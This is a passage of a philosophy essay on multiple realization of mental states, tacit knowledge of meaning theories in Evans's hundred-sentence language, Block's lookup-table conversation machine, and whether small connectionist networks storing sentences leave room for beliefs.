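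For the real definition, Lewis would use all the platitudes everyone knows about the causes and effects of mental states. He thinks "pain" means what it would have meant if someone had introduced it as part of a theory, though he doesn't think anyone did. Some of the platitudes may be false. Injury does not always cause pain, for instance, since a soldier may feel nothing until the battle is over. Lewis therefore lets a term name whatever comes closest to filling its role, provided it comes close enough. If the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, Y is still Peacock. But if nothing came close to filling the role of pain, there would be no pain, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things give off.

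Lewis also holds that a term names nothing if two candidates fill its role equally well. "Pain" would therefore name nothing if octopuses had circuits C and D that satisfied the three sentences as well as A and B do in humans. Lewis allows for this in a footnote, saying that an identification may hold for only one species or even one person. Pain is then activity in A for humans and activity in C for octopuses, much as "the goalkeeper" refers to a different person on each team. His definition thus requires uniformity within a system, since one state has to fill the whole role, but not across systems.

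### Octopuses and other creatures in pain

Hilary Putnam had already used octopuses to argue against the *brain-state theory*, the view that being in pain is being in a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. In *The Nature of Mental States*, which first appeared in 1967 under another title, he writes that a defender of this theory would have to find a state that is possible for the brain of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus, but impossible for the brain of any creature that can't feel pain. Any extraterrestrial that can feel pain would also have to be in this state when it is in pain.

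Putnam admits that all creatures in pain might share one physical state. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure, even though they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also always produce the same physical basis for pain. But the brain-state theory covers every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical bases in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that we can find such a case. A defender could still say that hunger is a single state, that of having either basis. Putnam replies only that this need not be taken seriously.

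The possibility that one kind of mental state has many physical realizers is now known as *multiple realization*. Putnam's alternative was to identify pain with a *functional state*. We describe an organism by a table that gives, for each combination of inner state and sensory input, the probabilities of its next state and of each movement. A table for the locked box would have two states and would fit both the box with a ball and the box with a switch. Lewis takes pain to be whatever fills the role, so humans and octopuses in pain are in different states, whereas Putnam holds that they share the state of having something that fills the role.

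Putnam argues that similar behaviour is good evidence of similar functional organization, but much weaker evidence of similar physical details. He also observes that part of the similarity in behaviour comes from how we use words. We would not call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed towards drinking, so it is hardly a discovery that thirsty animals with different brains tend to drink.

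### Fodor on money

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics and other sciences besides physics. One of his examples is Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. If silver coins and base-metal coins have the same face value, people spend the base metal and keep the silver. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but it may involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Fodor thought a single physical kind could cover them all only by an accident on a cosmic scale.

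Fodor rejects the view that reducing a law "*S*₁ brings about *S*₂" to physics requires matching *S*₁ to one physical kind and *S*₂ to another, and finding a physical law that connects the two. He requires only that *S*₁ and *S*₂ each match a list of physical kinds. If every kind on the first list leads, by its own physical law, to some kind on the second, the law about *S*₁ and *S*₂ has no exceptions. If some kind on the first list does not, the law has exceptions even though the laws of physics have none. Suppose a village used cheeses that rotted within a week as its good money. Nobody would hoard them, so Gresham's law would fail there without any law of physics failing. Economists could remove such exceptions by writing a separate law for each material that people use as money, but they would then have no law about money in general.

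Fodor thinks that joining the whole list with "or" does not generally produce a single physical kind that laws can be about. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. But he denies that it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat.

### Kim on jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim used this last point against Fodor. He granted that pain has many realizers, but argued that if a list of different realizers is unfit for laws, then so is pain.

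His model is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. We can take "jade is green" as an example of a general statement about it, ignoring jade of other colours. Philosophers usually expect a law to be *projectible*, meaning that each observed instance gives us some reason to expect the next one to be the same. "All the coins in my pocket are copper" is not projectible, because finding that some of the coins are copper gives us no reason to expect that the rest are.

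Suppose we check the records and find that all the millions of green samples were jadeite. Every sample was both jade and green, but none gives us any reason to think that nephrite is green. "Jade is green" is therefore two claims, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green, and we have a great deal of evidence for the first but none for the second.

Kim traces the problem to the hidden "or". Suppose every raven we have seen is black. Each one is also an instance of "everything that is a raven or a swan is black". If these instances made that statement well confirmed, its consequence "all swans are black" would be well confirmed too, even though we had looked only at ravens.

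One might object that we can divide any kind this way. Emeralds, for example, are either African or non-African, yet "all emeralds are green" is still projectible. Kim replies that a kind defined with "or" can be projectible when the things it joins are similar enough, as emeralds from different continents are. He thinks minerals must be similar in microstructure, because microstructure explains their colour, hardness and other properties.

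Kim then asks why pain should differ from jade. Suppose that one neural state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in imaginary Martians. Putnam and Fodor could answer that pain is a single, more abstract property, the property of having some state that fills pain's role. But Kim says that if only these three states fill the role, having some state that fills it is the same property as having the first, the second or the third.

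His example is the possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose we have confirmed this many times in humans. It is true of humans because of how the human brain works, and Martians have a different kind of brain. So the human evidence gives us no more reason to expect it to be true of Martians than green samples of jadeite give us to expect nephrite to be green.

Kim also argues that scientists group things into kinds by what they can cause, and that a particular pain can cause only what its realizer can cause, since otherwise it would have powers that nothing physical could account for. Realizers that differ in what they can cause therefore belong to different kinds, and so do the pains they realize. On this view there can be a science of human pain and another of reptilian pain, but a general psychology is only a collection of such sciences. Ruth Millikan, in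 *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, likewise concludes that if psychological terms name properties with many realizers, human, ape and Martian psychology are different sciences.

### Effects inside and outside the role

In his second argument, Kim assumes that the realizers of pain differ in their causal powers, but by definition they share at least the ones that define pain's role. As Fodor pointed out, neural events of different types need to be alike only in the respects psychologists use to classify them. In the toy theory, a state that did not make an animal pull away from injury would not be pain. "Pain makes animals pull away" is therefore true of every realizer, but only by definition, so we don't need evidence from one species to support it in another.

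Anxiety is not part of the toy theory, so we would have to find out separately for each species whether random pains cause it. We could add a fourth sentence, "pain at random intervals causes anxiety". Then anything that satisfied the theory would obey the supposed law, but we would have to discover whether Martians become anxious before we could say that they feel pain. Adding sentences to the role only moves the inductive risk from the law to the claim that the animal has the state. Kim notes that if we define mental states by a complete psychology, humans and Martians can't share any of them unless the whole psychology is true of both. The dispute is therefore about effects that are not part of the role.

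### Laws that hold across realizers

Fodor answered Kim in 1997. He argued that nothing could be jade without being jadeite or nephrite, so "jade" just stands for that list, whereas the list of possible realizers of pain is open and its members have their role in common. Whether any laws hold for all of them is a question about the world, which philosophers can't settle by looking at the logic of "or". In a passage that Loewer quotes in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, Fodor wrote that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". He took the success of sciences such as psychology and geology as evidence for laws that hold across different realizers, but admitted that he did not know why there should be any.

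If two unrelated minerals are a poor basis for a general law, an open-ended list of unrelated mechanisms is a worse one. Fodor's appeal to the success of other sciences is a stronger argument. Suppose psychologists found that unpredictable pain causes anxiety in rats, pigeons, fish and octopuses. This evidence would come from several mechanisms, whereas the jade samples all came from one mineral. It would be reasonable to expect the same result in the next species, even if nobody knew why it occurred.

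But without an explanation, we might suspect a coincidence. Barry Loewer reads Fodor as claiming that laws outside physics are independent of physical laws in reality, not just in our knowledge. Loewer grants that this would, in a sense, answer why there is anything except physics, but finds it "immensely implausible".

Gresham's law suggests a less mysterious explanation. People keep silver coins and spend base-metal ones because the silver is worth more, and they would do the same with any two kinds of money that keep well. The common cause is the behavior of the people who use the money, not the material it is made of. Evidence from coins therefore supports predictions about banknotes, but not about the village's cheeses, which don't keep well.

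Natural selection could do something similar for pain. An animal that goes on using an injured limb is likely to leave fewer descendants, whatever its nerve cells are like. This gives us some reason to expect animals with very different nervous systems to protect their injuries, even if our definition of pain doesn't mention that behavior. It gives us no reason to expect a drug that relieves pain in humans to work in octopuses, because the drug acts on a particular mechanism. Anxiety is harder to judge. We may expect it in unrelated species if staying on guard is useful to any animal that can't predict its injuries, but not if human anxiety is a side effect of how human brains work.

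### Pain in one species at a time

Another response is to give up general laws about pain and keep the laws about human pain. Lewis allows for this in a footnote, and Kim develops it in detail. For each species, we may be able to find a physical state that occurs when and only when the animal is in pain. Neuroscientists can then use that state to explain the psychological laws that hold for that species. Kim calls this kind of explanation *local reduction*.

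But even a single species may be too varied for this, because people's brains differ and change with age and after injury. Kim answers that neuroscientists already assume people are similar enough for the research to be worthwhile, though he thinks humans are probably less alike than cars of the same model. He considers this similarity fortunate. Without it, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, but a science of human psychology would be impossible.

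The philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection. He asked what human pain and canine pain have in common that makes both of them pain, if they are different physical states. Kim replies that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that anyone who defines pain by its role can't ask for more. We can then either accept pain as a mixed kind, or say that "pain" expresses a useful concept that doesn't correspond to a single property. Kim compares the second option to our view of tables. Nobody denies that tables exist just because there are no scientific laws about them.

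The weakness of this response is that scientists do make inferences from one species to another. They test painkillers on rats, for example, to learn something about humans. Kim can allow this because he cares about similar physical structure, not species as such. Rats and humans inherited much of their nervous systems from a common ancestor. Millikan thinks that many sciences study *historical kinds*, whose members are alike because of such shared origins. But then researchers need to know how far the similarity extends before they can decide which animals belong together, and "human pain" may be too broad a category for some purposes and too narrow for others.

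### How different are the realizers?

The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger question a premise that Kim and Fodor share, that mental states have many different realizers. Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one do not count as different realizers of a corkscrew, because the choice of metal does not affect how they remove a cork. A corkscrew with two wings and a waiter's corkscrew with a single lever do work in different ways, but Shapiro argued that there is then little to say about both of them beyond the fact that they remove corks.

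Shapiro posed this as a dilemma about multiple realization in general. If the supposed realizers differ only in ways that do not matter to their function, there is only one realizer. If they differ in ways that do matter, they will share few interesting laws. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, describes Shapiro as trying to protect biology, psychology and the social sciences from the consequences of denying that multiple realization is widespread. Many philosophers had based the independence of these sciences on multiple realization.

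Polger reconsidered the case for identifying sensations with brain processes in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*. In a 2016 book, he and Shapiro developed the argument that a physical difference between two systems counts as multiple realization only if it is a difference in how they perform the function they share. Octopus and human brains obviously differ, but to show that they differ in how they produce pain, one would have to know the relevant mechanism in both.

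Putnam's example of the eye supports part of their argument. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens that projects an image onto a retina. If a cloudy lens blurs a person's vision, we can expect it to blur an octopus's too, because the optics are the same. But human eyes focus by changing the shape of the lens, and octopus eyes by moving it. Human lenses stiffen with age, which makes it harder for people to focus on nearby things. That gives us no reason to expect the same trouble in an octopus with a stiff lens. Whether the two eyes count as the same realizer therefore depends on which effect we want to predict.

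Shapiro's dilemma is therefore too simple. Two mechanisms can work differently and still share laws that go beyond their function if something else constrains both, as the physics of light constrains eyes. But he and Polger are right that we can't tell how much two realizers share just from the fact that they are made of different materials.

### What evidence from one kind needs to support another

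A small calculation shows how much depends on a shared cause. Suppose that before we see any jade, we give each mineral a 50% chance of being green. If the two colours are unrelated, learning that jadeite is green leaves the chance for nephrite at 50%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that something common to both minerals makes them the same colour. Learning that jadeite is green then raises the chance for nephrite to

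0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Because of the shared cause, the colour of jadeite is good evidence about nephrite, even though the minerals have different structures. Without that cause, examining more jadeite would not help us learn about nephrite, however many samples we had.

Kim and Fodor disagree about what could justify a figure like 80% for pain. Kim thinks only physical similarity could, so human evidence applies only to creatures whose nervous systems resemble ours in the relevant way. Fodor thinks a shared role can be enough, although he could not explain why. The examples of money and eyes suggest that a shared role can be enough when the same outside pressures act on everything that fills it, but only for predicting effects that those pressures influence. Observing that an octopus has a state that fills the role of pain may therefore justify predicting that the octopus will protect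 a wound, but not that a human painkiller will relieve that state.

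## Two speakers of a hundred-sentence language

Two people who speak the same language may also differ internally. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) compared them to bushes trimmed into identical elephant shapes. The twigs and branches are arranged differently in each bush, but the bushes look alike from the outside.

Other people correct how a speaker uses words, but they can correct only what they see and hear. Quine, an American philosopher at Harvard, describes how adults teach a child to say "ouch". They approve the word when the child winces and discourage it when the child is plainly unhurt, though they never feel the child's pain. A man who can't tell red from green can still learn to call mostly the right things red, perhaps by using differences in brightness. As long as his answers are right, nobody has a reason to correct how he reaches them.

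The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar, a system of rules that they use to speak and understand but usually cannot state. In 1970 Quine objected that two grammars can allow exactly the same sentences. For example, one grammar might produce "Ben is liked by Nancy" by transforming "Nancy likes Ben", while another produces each sentence separately. If both grammars allow the same English sentences, what makes one of them the speaker's own?

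The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes his example of two schools in Denmark. Boys at one school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, while boys at the other use a modern grammar that allows the same sentences, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's English, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Similarly, the equations of physics fit the movements of a cyclist who has never heard of them, but don't guide him. We know which grammar guides a Danish boy because we know which school he went to. But children who pick up English at home have studied neither grammar, so Chomsky needed other evidence of what guides them.

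### Evans's two speakers

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such evidence in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language of 100 sentences. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*, and each sentence is a predicate followed by a name. If *a* names John and *F* means "bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. If *b* names Harry and *G* means "happy", then *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

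Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of this language. The first is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The second has only 21, ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for putting them together. It derives the meaning of *Fa* from three of them:

1. *a* names John.
2. *F* is true of a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
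3. A predicate followed by a name makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of the thing named.

It follows that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The two theories agree about all 100 sentences, just as the two grammars in Denmark do.

Imagine two speakers, Lena and Paul, who both understand every sentence. Lena has 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Paul has 20 states, one for each word. Two of these states combine whenever he understands a sentence, and each state helps him understand ten sentences.

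If dispositions are only tendencies to respond, Lena and Paul have the same ones. Evans therefore used the word in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, in which a disposition is an underlying state that causes the responses. As with thirst, positing fewer states is not itself evidence that they exist, so Evans needed observations that would differ between speakers like Lena and speakers like Paul.

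### Learning and losing a word

Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences that contain *F* and the nine others that contain *a*. Paul can compare *Fa* with *Fb* to work out what *F* contributes to both. He can also use *Ga* to work out what *G* contributes, and *Fb* to work out what *b* contributes. So when he first hears *Gb*, he understands it to mean that Harry is happy. Paul can work out the other 81 sentences from these 19, whereas Lena has to learn each of the 81 separately.

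This is evidence about how Paul learned the language, but not necessarily about how he uses it now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for arguments from language learning, comparing the knowledge used in learning to training wheels, which cyclists take off once they can ride. Paul might have worked out the meanings of all 100 sentences, memorized them as a list and forgotten how he worked them out, which would make him like Lena.

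Evans's other kind of evidence is which sentences speakers stop understanding together through forgetfulness, illness or injury. If Paul loses his state for *F*, he stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it, but still understands the other 90. If Lena loses one state, she stops understanding one sentence. She could lose ten sentences by losing ten states, but they probably wouldn't all share a word. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences out of 100, and all ten share a word in only 20 of them. If her losses were random, the chance that all ten sentences would share a word would be about one in 870 billion.

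It would also be informative if someone stopped understanding *Fa* but still understood *Fb* and *Ga*. This could easily happen to Lena. It would be hard to explain in Paul, because his understanding of *Fb* shows that his state for *F* still works, and his understanding of *Ga* shows that his state for *a* does. The injury would have to affect only the connection between the two states.

### Changing what a word means

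*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts an example from the philosopher Martin Davies that shows how patterns of loss can mislead. A speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in separate memory cells, arranged in ten rows and ten columns and kept alive by two kinds of nutrient. We can suppose that each row holds the sentences with one predicate, and that one nutrient flows along the rows. If the supply to row *F* fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences that contain *F*, just as Paul would. All ten depend on one supply, but that supply has nothing to do with *F* meaning "bald", because it would keep the cells alive whatever they contained.

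Changing what a word means can distinguish this speaker from Paul. Suppose a teacher says that *Fa* is true if John is grey-haired, not if he is bald. The sentence is still about John, so Paul's state for *F* changes. He then also understands *Fb* as saying that Harry is grey-haired, though nobody has mentioned *Fb*. In Davies's speaker, only the cell for *Fa* changes. Lena also changes only her understanding of *Fa*, unless she consciously works out that the other nine sentences containing *F* should change too. The evidence therefore has to come from changes that happen without such reasoning.

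The 2020 discussion expresses doubt that this settles the matter, because one could invent something like the nutrients for revision too, such as a mechanism that copies any correction from one cell to the rest of its row. The speaker would then pass the revision test, but an injury to a single cell could still remove *Fa* and leave *Fb* and *Ga* intact. If no injury or correction ever separated the ten cells, it would be hard to say why they did not together make up one state for *F*.

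### Davies's common cause and his five per cent

Davies generalized Evans's requirement in "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a 5% Difference Matter?" (1987). He required the causes of a speaker's understanding to match the derivations in the theory. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, then one state of the speaker must help explain why she understands each of them. The axiom for *F*, for instance, appears in ten derivations, so a speaker who tacitly knows it must have one state that contributes to her understanding of all ten sentences. Heal (1994) called this the best current account of tacit knowledge of a theory.

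The five per cent in the title is the difference between 20 axioms and 21. We can do without a separate axiom for combining names with predicates if we build it into the axioms for the predicates. The axiom for *F* then becomes "*F* followed by a name makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named is bald". The other nine predicates have similar axioms. Together with the ten axioms for names, that makes 20, and they still give the same meanings for all 100 sentences.

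Davies thought that even here, speakers could be distinguished by how they revise their understanding. Suppose a speaker discovers that sentences in this language are about the past, so that *Fa* means that John was bald. If she has a separate state for putting words together, one change to that state corrects all 100 sentences. If her knowledge of how to combine words is spread over ten predicate states, changing one state corrects only ten sentences, so she needs ten changes to correct them all.

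The speakers would differ in the same way after an injury. Damage to the separate state would remove the whole language at once, while damage to only one of the other speaker's 20 states could not. In practice, damage to the separate state would be hard to distinguish from general damage to hearing or attention. Revision is better evidence, because a loss of attention would not give 100 sentences new meanings.

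### Poisoned food and the limits of belief

Evans called these states tacit knowledge but denied that they were beliefs. His example was a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it sick and that it now avoids the food. A person who believes a food is poisonous might keep it away from her children, feed it to an enemy or take a little each day to build up resistance. Wright remarks that we would have more reason to credit the rat with a belief if it put the food in an experimenter's tea.

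Evans held that a belief can serve many projects, depending on what else a person believes and wants. Paul's belief that *Fa* means that John is bald meets this condition, since he can use it to inform someone, to lie or to decide to keep quiet. His state for *F*, however, only gives him beliefs about what sentences mean, and no desire seems able to lead him to use it for anything else. Evans also thought that Paul could have the state without having the concepts a theorist uses to describe it.

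Philosophers disagree about whether such a state can be knowledge. The 2020 discussion concludes that it is not, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. Waights Hickman argues that speakers do have implicit knowledge of semantic facts and principles, which they can use in reasoning. This dispute does not affect the tests, because a state can be responsible for ten sentences whether or not we call it knowledge, just as a rat's training can leave a trace that isn't a belief.

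### Wright's objections

Crispin Wright agreed that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he denied that it favours a theory about the meanings of words. Suppose doctors find that patients who lose any of the ten sentences containing *a* always lose all ten. One could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and explain this finding by adding that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing *a*. This addition mentions the sign *a* but not John. Why, then, should we say that Paul tacitly knows that *a* names John?

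Alexander Miller replied that a theory is a theory of meaning if we accept it only on the condition that it gives the right meanings, whatever its axioms are about. But this does not explain what Paul's state has to do with John. A better reply appeals to how Paul revises his understanding. Suppose Paul learns that *a* really names Jack, and he then takes all ten of his sentences with *a* to be about Jack instead of John. Wright's addition doesn't predict this, since it would be just as true if the shared state were a supply of nutrients. To predict the change, we have to say that the state contributes John to the meaning of each sentence before the correction and Jack afterwards. The longer description then contains what the axiom about *a* was supposed to tell us.

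Wright also noticed that Evans gave Paul 20 states but described him with a theory that has 21 axioms. On Evans's definitions, anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already understands their combinations, so no state is left for the 21st axiom to describe. Davies's revision test suggests that this axiom describes a further state if one change can alter the meaning of every combination, and that otherwise the theory with 20 axioms describes the speaker better.

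A third objection is that the definitions are circular. According to Evans, someone tacitly knows what *a* names if she correctly understands any sentence that combines *a* with a predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows. But he defines tacit knowledge of a predicate's meaning in terms of tacit knowledge of what names refer to. Wright accepted that we ordinarily think of understanding words in this way, and that the circularity may be harmless if the aim is only description. He still wanted an account of a disposition to state when that disposition operates without relying on another disposition defined in terms of it.

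David Lewis's method for defining pain and distress together seems to provide this. We can say that Paul has 20 states, and that a different pair of them jointly causes him to understand each sentence. The state for *F* is then the one that helps cause him to understand all ten sentences containing *F*. This definition describes the whole system at once, using only sentences and what Paul takes them to mean, so we don't have to understand "knowing a name" first.

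Wright's remaining complaint was that, if Evans were right, philosophers should have studied how people acquire and lose words before deciding what kinds of words their theories need. Instead, they had relied mostly on competent speakers' intuitions about meaning and taken their categories more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege.

Wright suggested thinking of a theory of meaning as a computer program instead. We might explain how homing pigeons find their way by first designing a program that turns information about an unfamiliar place into directions for flying home. This step requires no empirical research. Biologists would then have to find out how, if at all, a pigeon's body carries out the program. Wright thought the same approach could work for speakers, and he saw no reason in advance to expect exactly one internal state for each axiom.

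This makes sense of what philosophers were doing, but it postpones Quine's question. Lena and Paul give the same answers, so a list program and a word-by-word program would both fit either of them. To find out which program Paul's brain runs, someone still has to look for states that several sentences share. Wright himself thought evidence about learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we accept.

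### A machine that looks up its answers

Lena's list is short enough to memorize. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a similar list for whole conversations in English. He was arguing against the idea, based on a test Alan Turing proposed, that a machine is intelligent if it can converse by typed messages as sensibly as a person.

Block's programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When a judge types a first sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. Every reply is sensible because the programmers chose it in advance. The machine could pass an hour-long test just by matching strings of letters. Block concluded that the intelligence in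 its answers belonged to the programmers.

Nobody could build this machine in practice. Even in Evans's language, a conversation of ten sentences can go in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different ways. A computer that listed a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years to finish, and someone would still have to decide which were sensible. Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. If it is, the capacity for sensible conversation does not guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

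Loss and revision would reveal the machine's structure, as they reveal Lena's. If an engineer erases one conversation about bald men, the machine can still discuss baldness in all the others. If the engineer corrects what "bald" means in one conversation, the rest stay the same. The word occurs in an enormous number of entries, but the machine has no state for "bald" that they all depend on. Its search procedure affects every reply, much as the nutrients affect every cell, but it would work the same way whatever the entries meant.

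Block's example also counts against Jerry Fodor's 1968 argument about tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor argued that if an optimal simulation of an organism works through certain instructions, the organism tacitly knows those instructions, because like effects have like causes. Block's machine and an English speaker could behave the same way for an hour from very different causes. Fodor could reply that a gigantic list is not an optimal simulation. But he would need a standard for "optimal" that goes beyond matching what the organism does, and a reason to think that organisms meet this standard too.

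### One state for each word in each speaker

Evans's posit requires uniformity within a speaker. For Paul to tacitly know what *F* means, a single state must be involved in his understanding of all ten sentences that contain *F*. But a speaker can meet this condition for one word and not for another. An English speaker might understand "kick" through a single state in "kick the ball" and "kick the door", but understand the idiom "kick the bucket" as a whole. A mistake about what "kick" means could then affect their understanding of the first two phrases but not the third.

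The posited states need not be the same in every speaker. Suppose a third speaker, Petra, has been blind from birth and learned by touch what baldness is, while Paul's state for *F* draws on memories of what bald people look like. If each has a single state underlying all ten sentences that contain *F*, both tacitly know what *F* means, although their states differ. Lena agrees with them about every sentence but has no such state. In Quine's image, the twigs can differ from bush to bush, but each bush needs one branch that supports everything a given word contributes.

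Only some of what doctors learn from Paul applies to Petra, as with pain in different species. If she loses *F*, she should lose the same ten sentences, but her injury may be in a different part of the brain than Paul's.

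## Small networks that store sentences

Evans could decide what was inside Lena and Paul because he invented them, but we have to examine a trained neural network to learn what is inside it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained two small networks to judge whether sentences are true, and found no part of either network that stored a particular sentence. They argued that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs.

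### Sixteen sentences in 73 numbers

The first network, Network A, has 16 input units, one output unit and four *hidden units* in between. A sentence enters as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest:

| Sentence | Subject | Rest | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
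| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |

Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output unit. Each connection has a *weight*, which multiplies the number passing along it. Each hidden unit adds up what it receives, plus a constant called its *bias*, and turns the total into an activation. The output unit does the same. Everything the network has learned is stored in 73 numbers, which are its 68 weights and five biases.

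Ramsey and colleagues set these numbers by back-propagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts each weight and bias slightly to reduce the error. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

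Every weight that helps with one sentence also helps with others, so no weight stores only the information that dogs have fur. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, which act on the hidden units through 32 weights. "Dogs have legs" switches on six of the same inputs, so it shares 24 of those weights, and both sentences use all four hidden units.

Network B learned the same 16 sentences as network A, plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights and biases differed from A's in many places, and the differences did not correspond to the extra sentence. If each sentence had its own place, B would have been A with something added.

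The published encoding complicates this comparison because "Fish have eggs" switches on two input units that none of the other 16 sentences use. In Network B, the eight weights leading from those two units therefore affect only that sentence, and setting them to zero would not change any other answer. It might or might not make the network reject "Fish have eggs". An encoding that reused the other sentences' input units would have illustrated the argument better.

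### What beliefs would have to be

The argument depends on a premise about what beliefs are. Ramsey and colleagues say that common sense is committed to *propositional modularity*, the claim that beliefs and similar states are functionally discrete, can be interpreted as being about something, and help cause other such states and behaviour.

A belief is functionally discrete only if a person can gain or lose it more or less by itself. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this can't be quite right, because Henry would also have forgotten that the keys are in a kitchen appliance. But she accepts something like it.

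The causal part of the claim is more demanding. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler said he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either of these last two beliefs could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about which one led him to infer it, and that the other may have played no part.

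In a *semantic network*, an older kind of memory model, each stored proposition is a separate node linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can therefore delete one proposition without changing the rest, and can check which nodes became active during a particular search.

Network A uses the same weights, biases and hidden units to process every sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. If so, nothing in the network is a belief in the common-sense meaning of the word.

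### From a toy network to no beliefs

*Eliminativism* about something is the view that it does not exist. Most of us are eliminativists about witches and about caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat. Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist either. These networks must spread their information widely over the weights, and their hidden units must not stand for anything recognisable. The model must also be a theory of memory itself, competing with semantic networks, rather than a description of how neurons implement a semantic network.

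Replacing a theory does not always eliminate the things it described. Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's badly mistaken theory of the planets without showing that planets don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding when a theory's entities should be discarded along with it. They ask whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to be the old entity under another description, which they admit is a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan would be much more lenient. He expected "belief" to pick out some information-bearing inner state, even if that state had only a few of the properties we now ascribe to beliefs.

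Their second argument comes from Jerry Fodor. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly more or fewer sentences. But the weights and units of these networks have nothing in common that would support a law. The class of networks that store this sentence is "a chaotically disjunctive set", whereas common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a kind we can generalise about.

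This is close to Kim's argument about jade, and Fodor's own work on money supplies an answer. He denied that each term in a law of economics must correspond to a single physical kind, so a law about believers need not correspond to a single kind of weight pattern either. The second argument works only against someone who requires systems to be uniform at the level of weights.

### Replies

The easiest objection is that Network A is a toy model. Henry can learn where the keys are from one remark, while the network needs retraining to add a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection, that networks in which activity flows only forward are too weak even for short-term memory. If such networks are bad models of people, that makes the conditional claim less interesting but does not refute it.

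Egan argues that the lack of a separate part for each sentence doesn't show that a stored sentence has no effects, unless only separate parts can have effects. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, even though the chemical structure that realizes it may have no special standing in biochemistry. In the same way, a belief could be discrete in psychology without being a discrete piece of the network. This answers the claim that a spread-out state can't be a cause, but it doesn't yet explain what would make it true that Clouseau's belief about the train, and not his belief about the hotel, led him to his conclusion.

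#### Clusters of activations

Andy Clark, a British philosopher, looked for order in hidden-unit activations. His favourite case was NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its designers recorded the average pattern on its 80 hidden units for each letter-sound pairing. They then applied *cluster analysis*, which joins the two closest patterns into a group, then the next closest, and so on until all the patterns are in one tree. The vowels ended up on one main branch and the consonants on the other. Networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with different weights but almost the same tree.

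So networks can share something that is not apparent from a list of their weights, which weakens the second argument. The philosopher Nicholas Shea later proposed that clusters of activations, not single activations, carry content in such networks.

Clusters help less with the first argument. An activation pattern exists only while the network is processing an input, but most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when we weren't thinking about it. One can reply that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but object that they aren't separate from one another, because the same weights dispose the network to respond one way to the hotel and another way to the train.

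In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark accepts that science will give us very different ways of describing what the brain represents, but denies that this counts against ordinary talk of beliefs.

#### Vectors as causes

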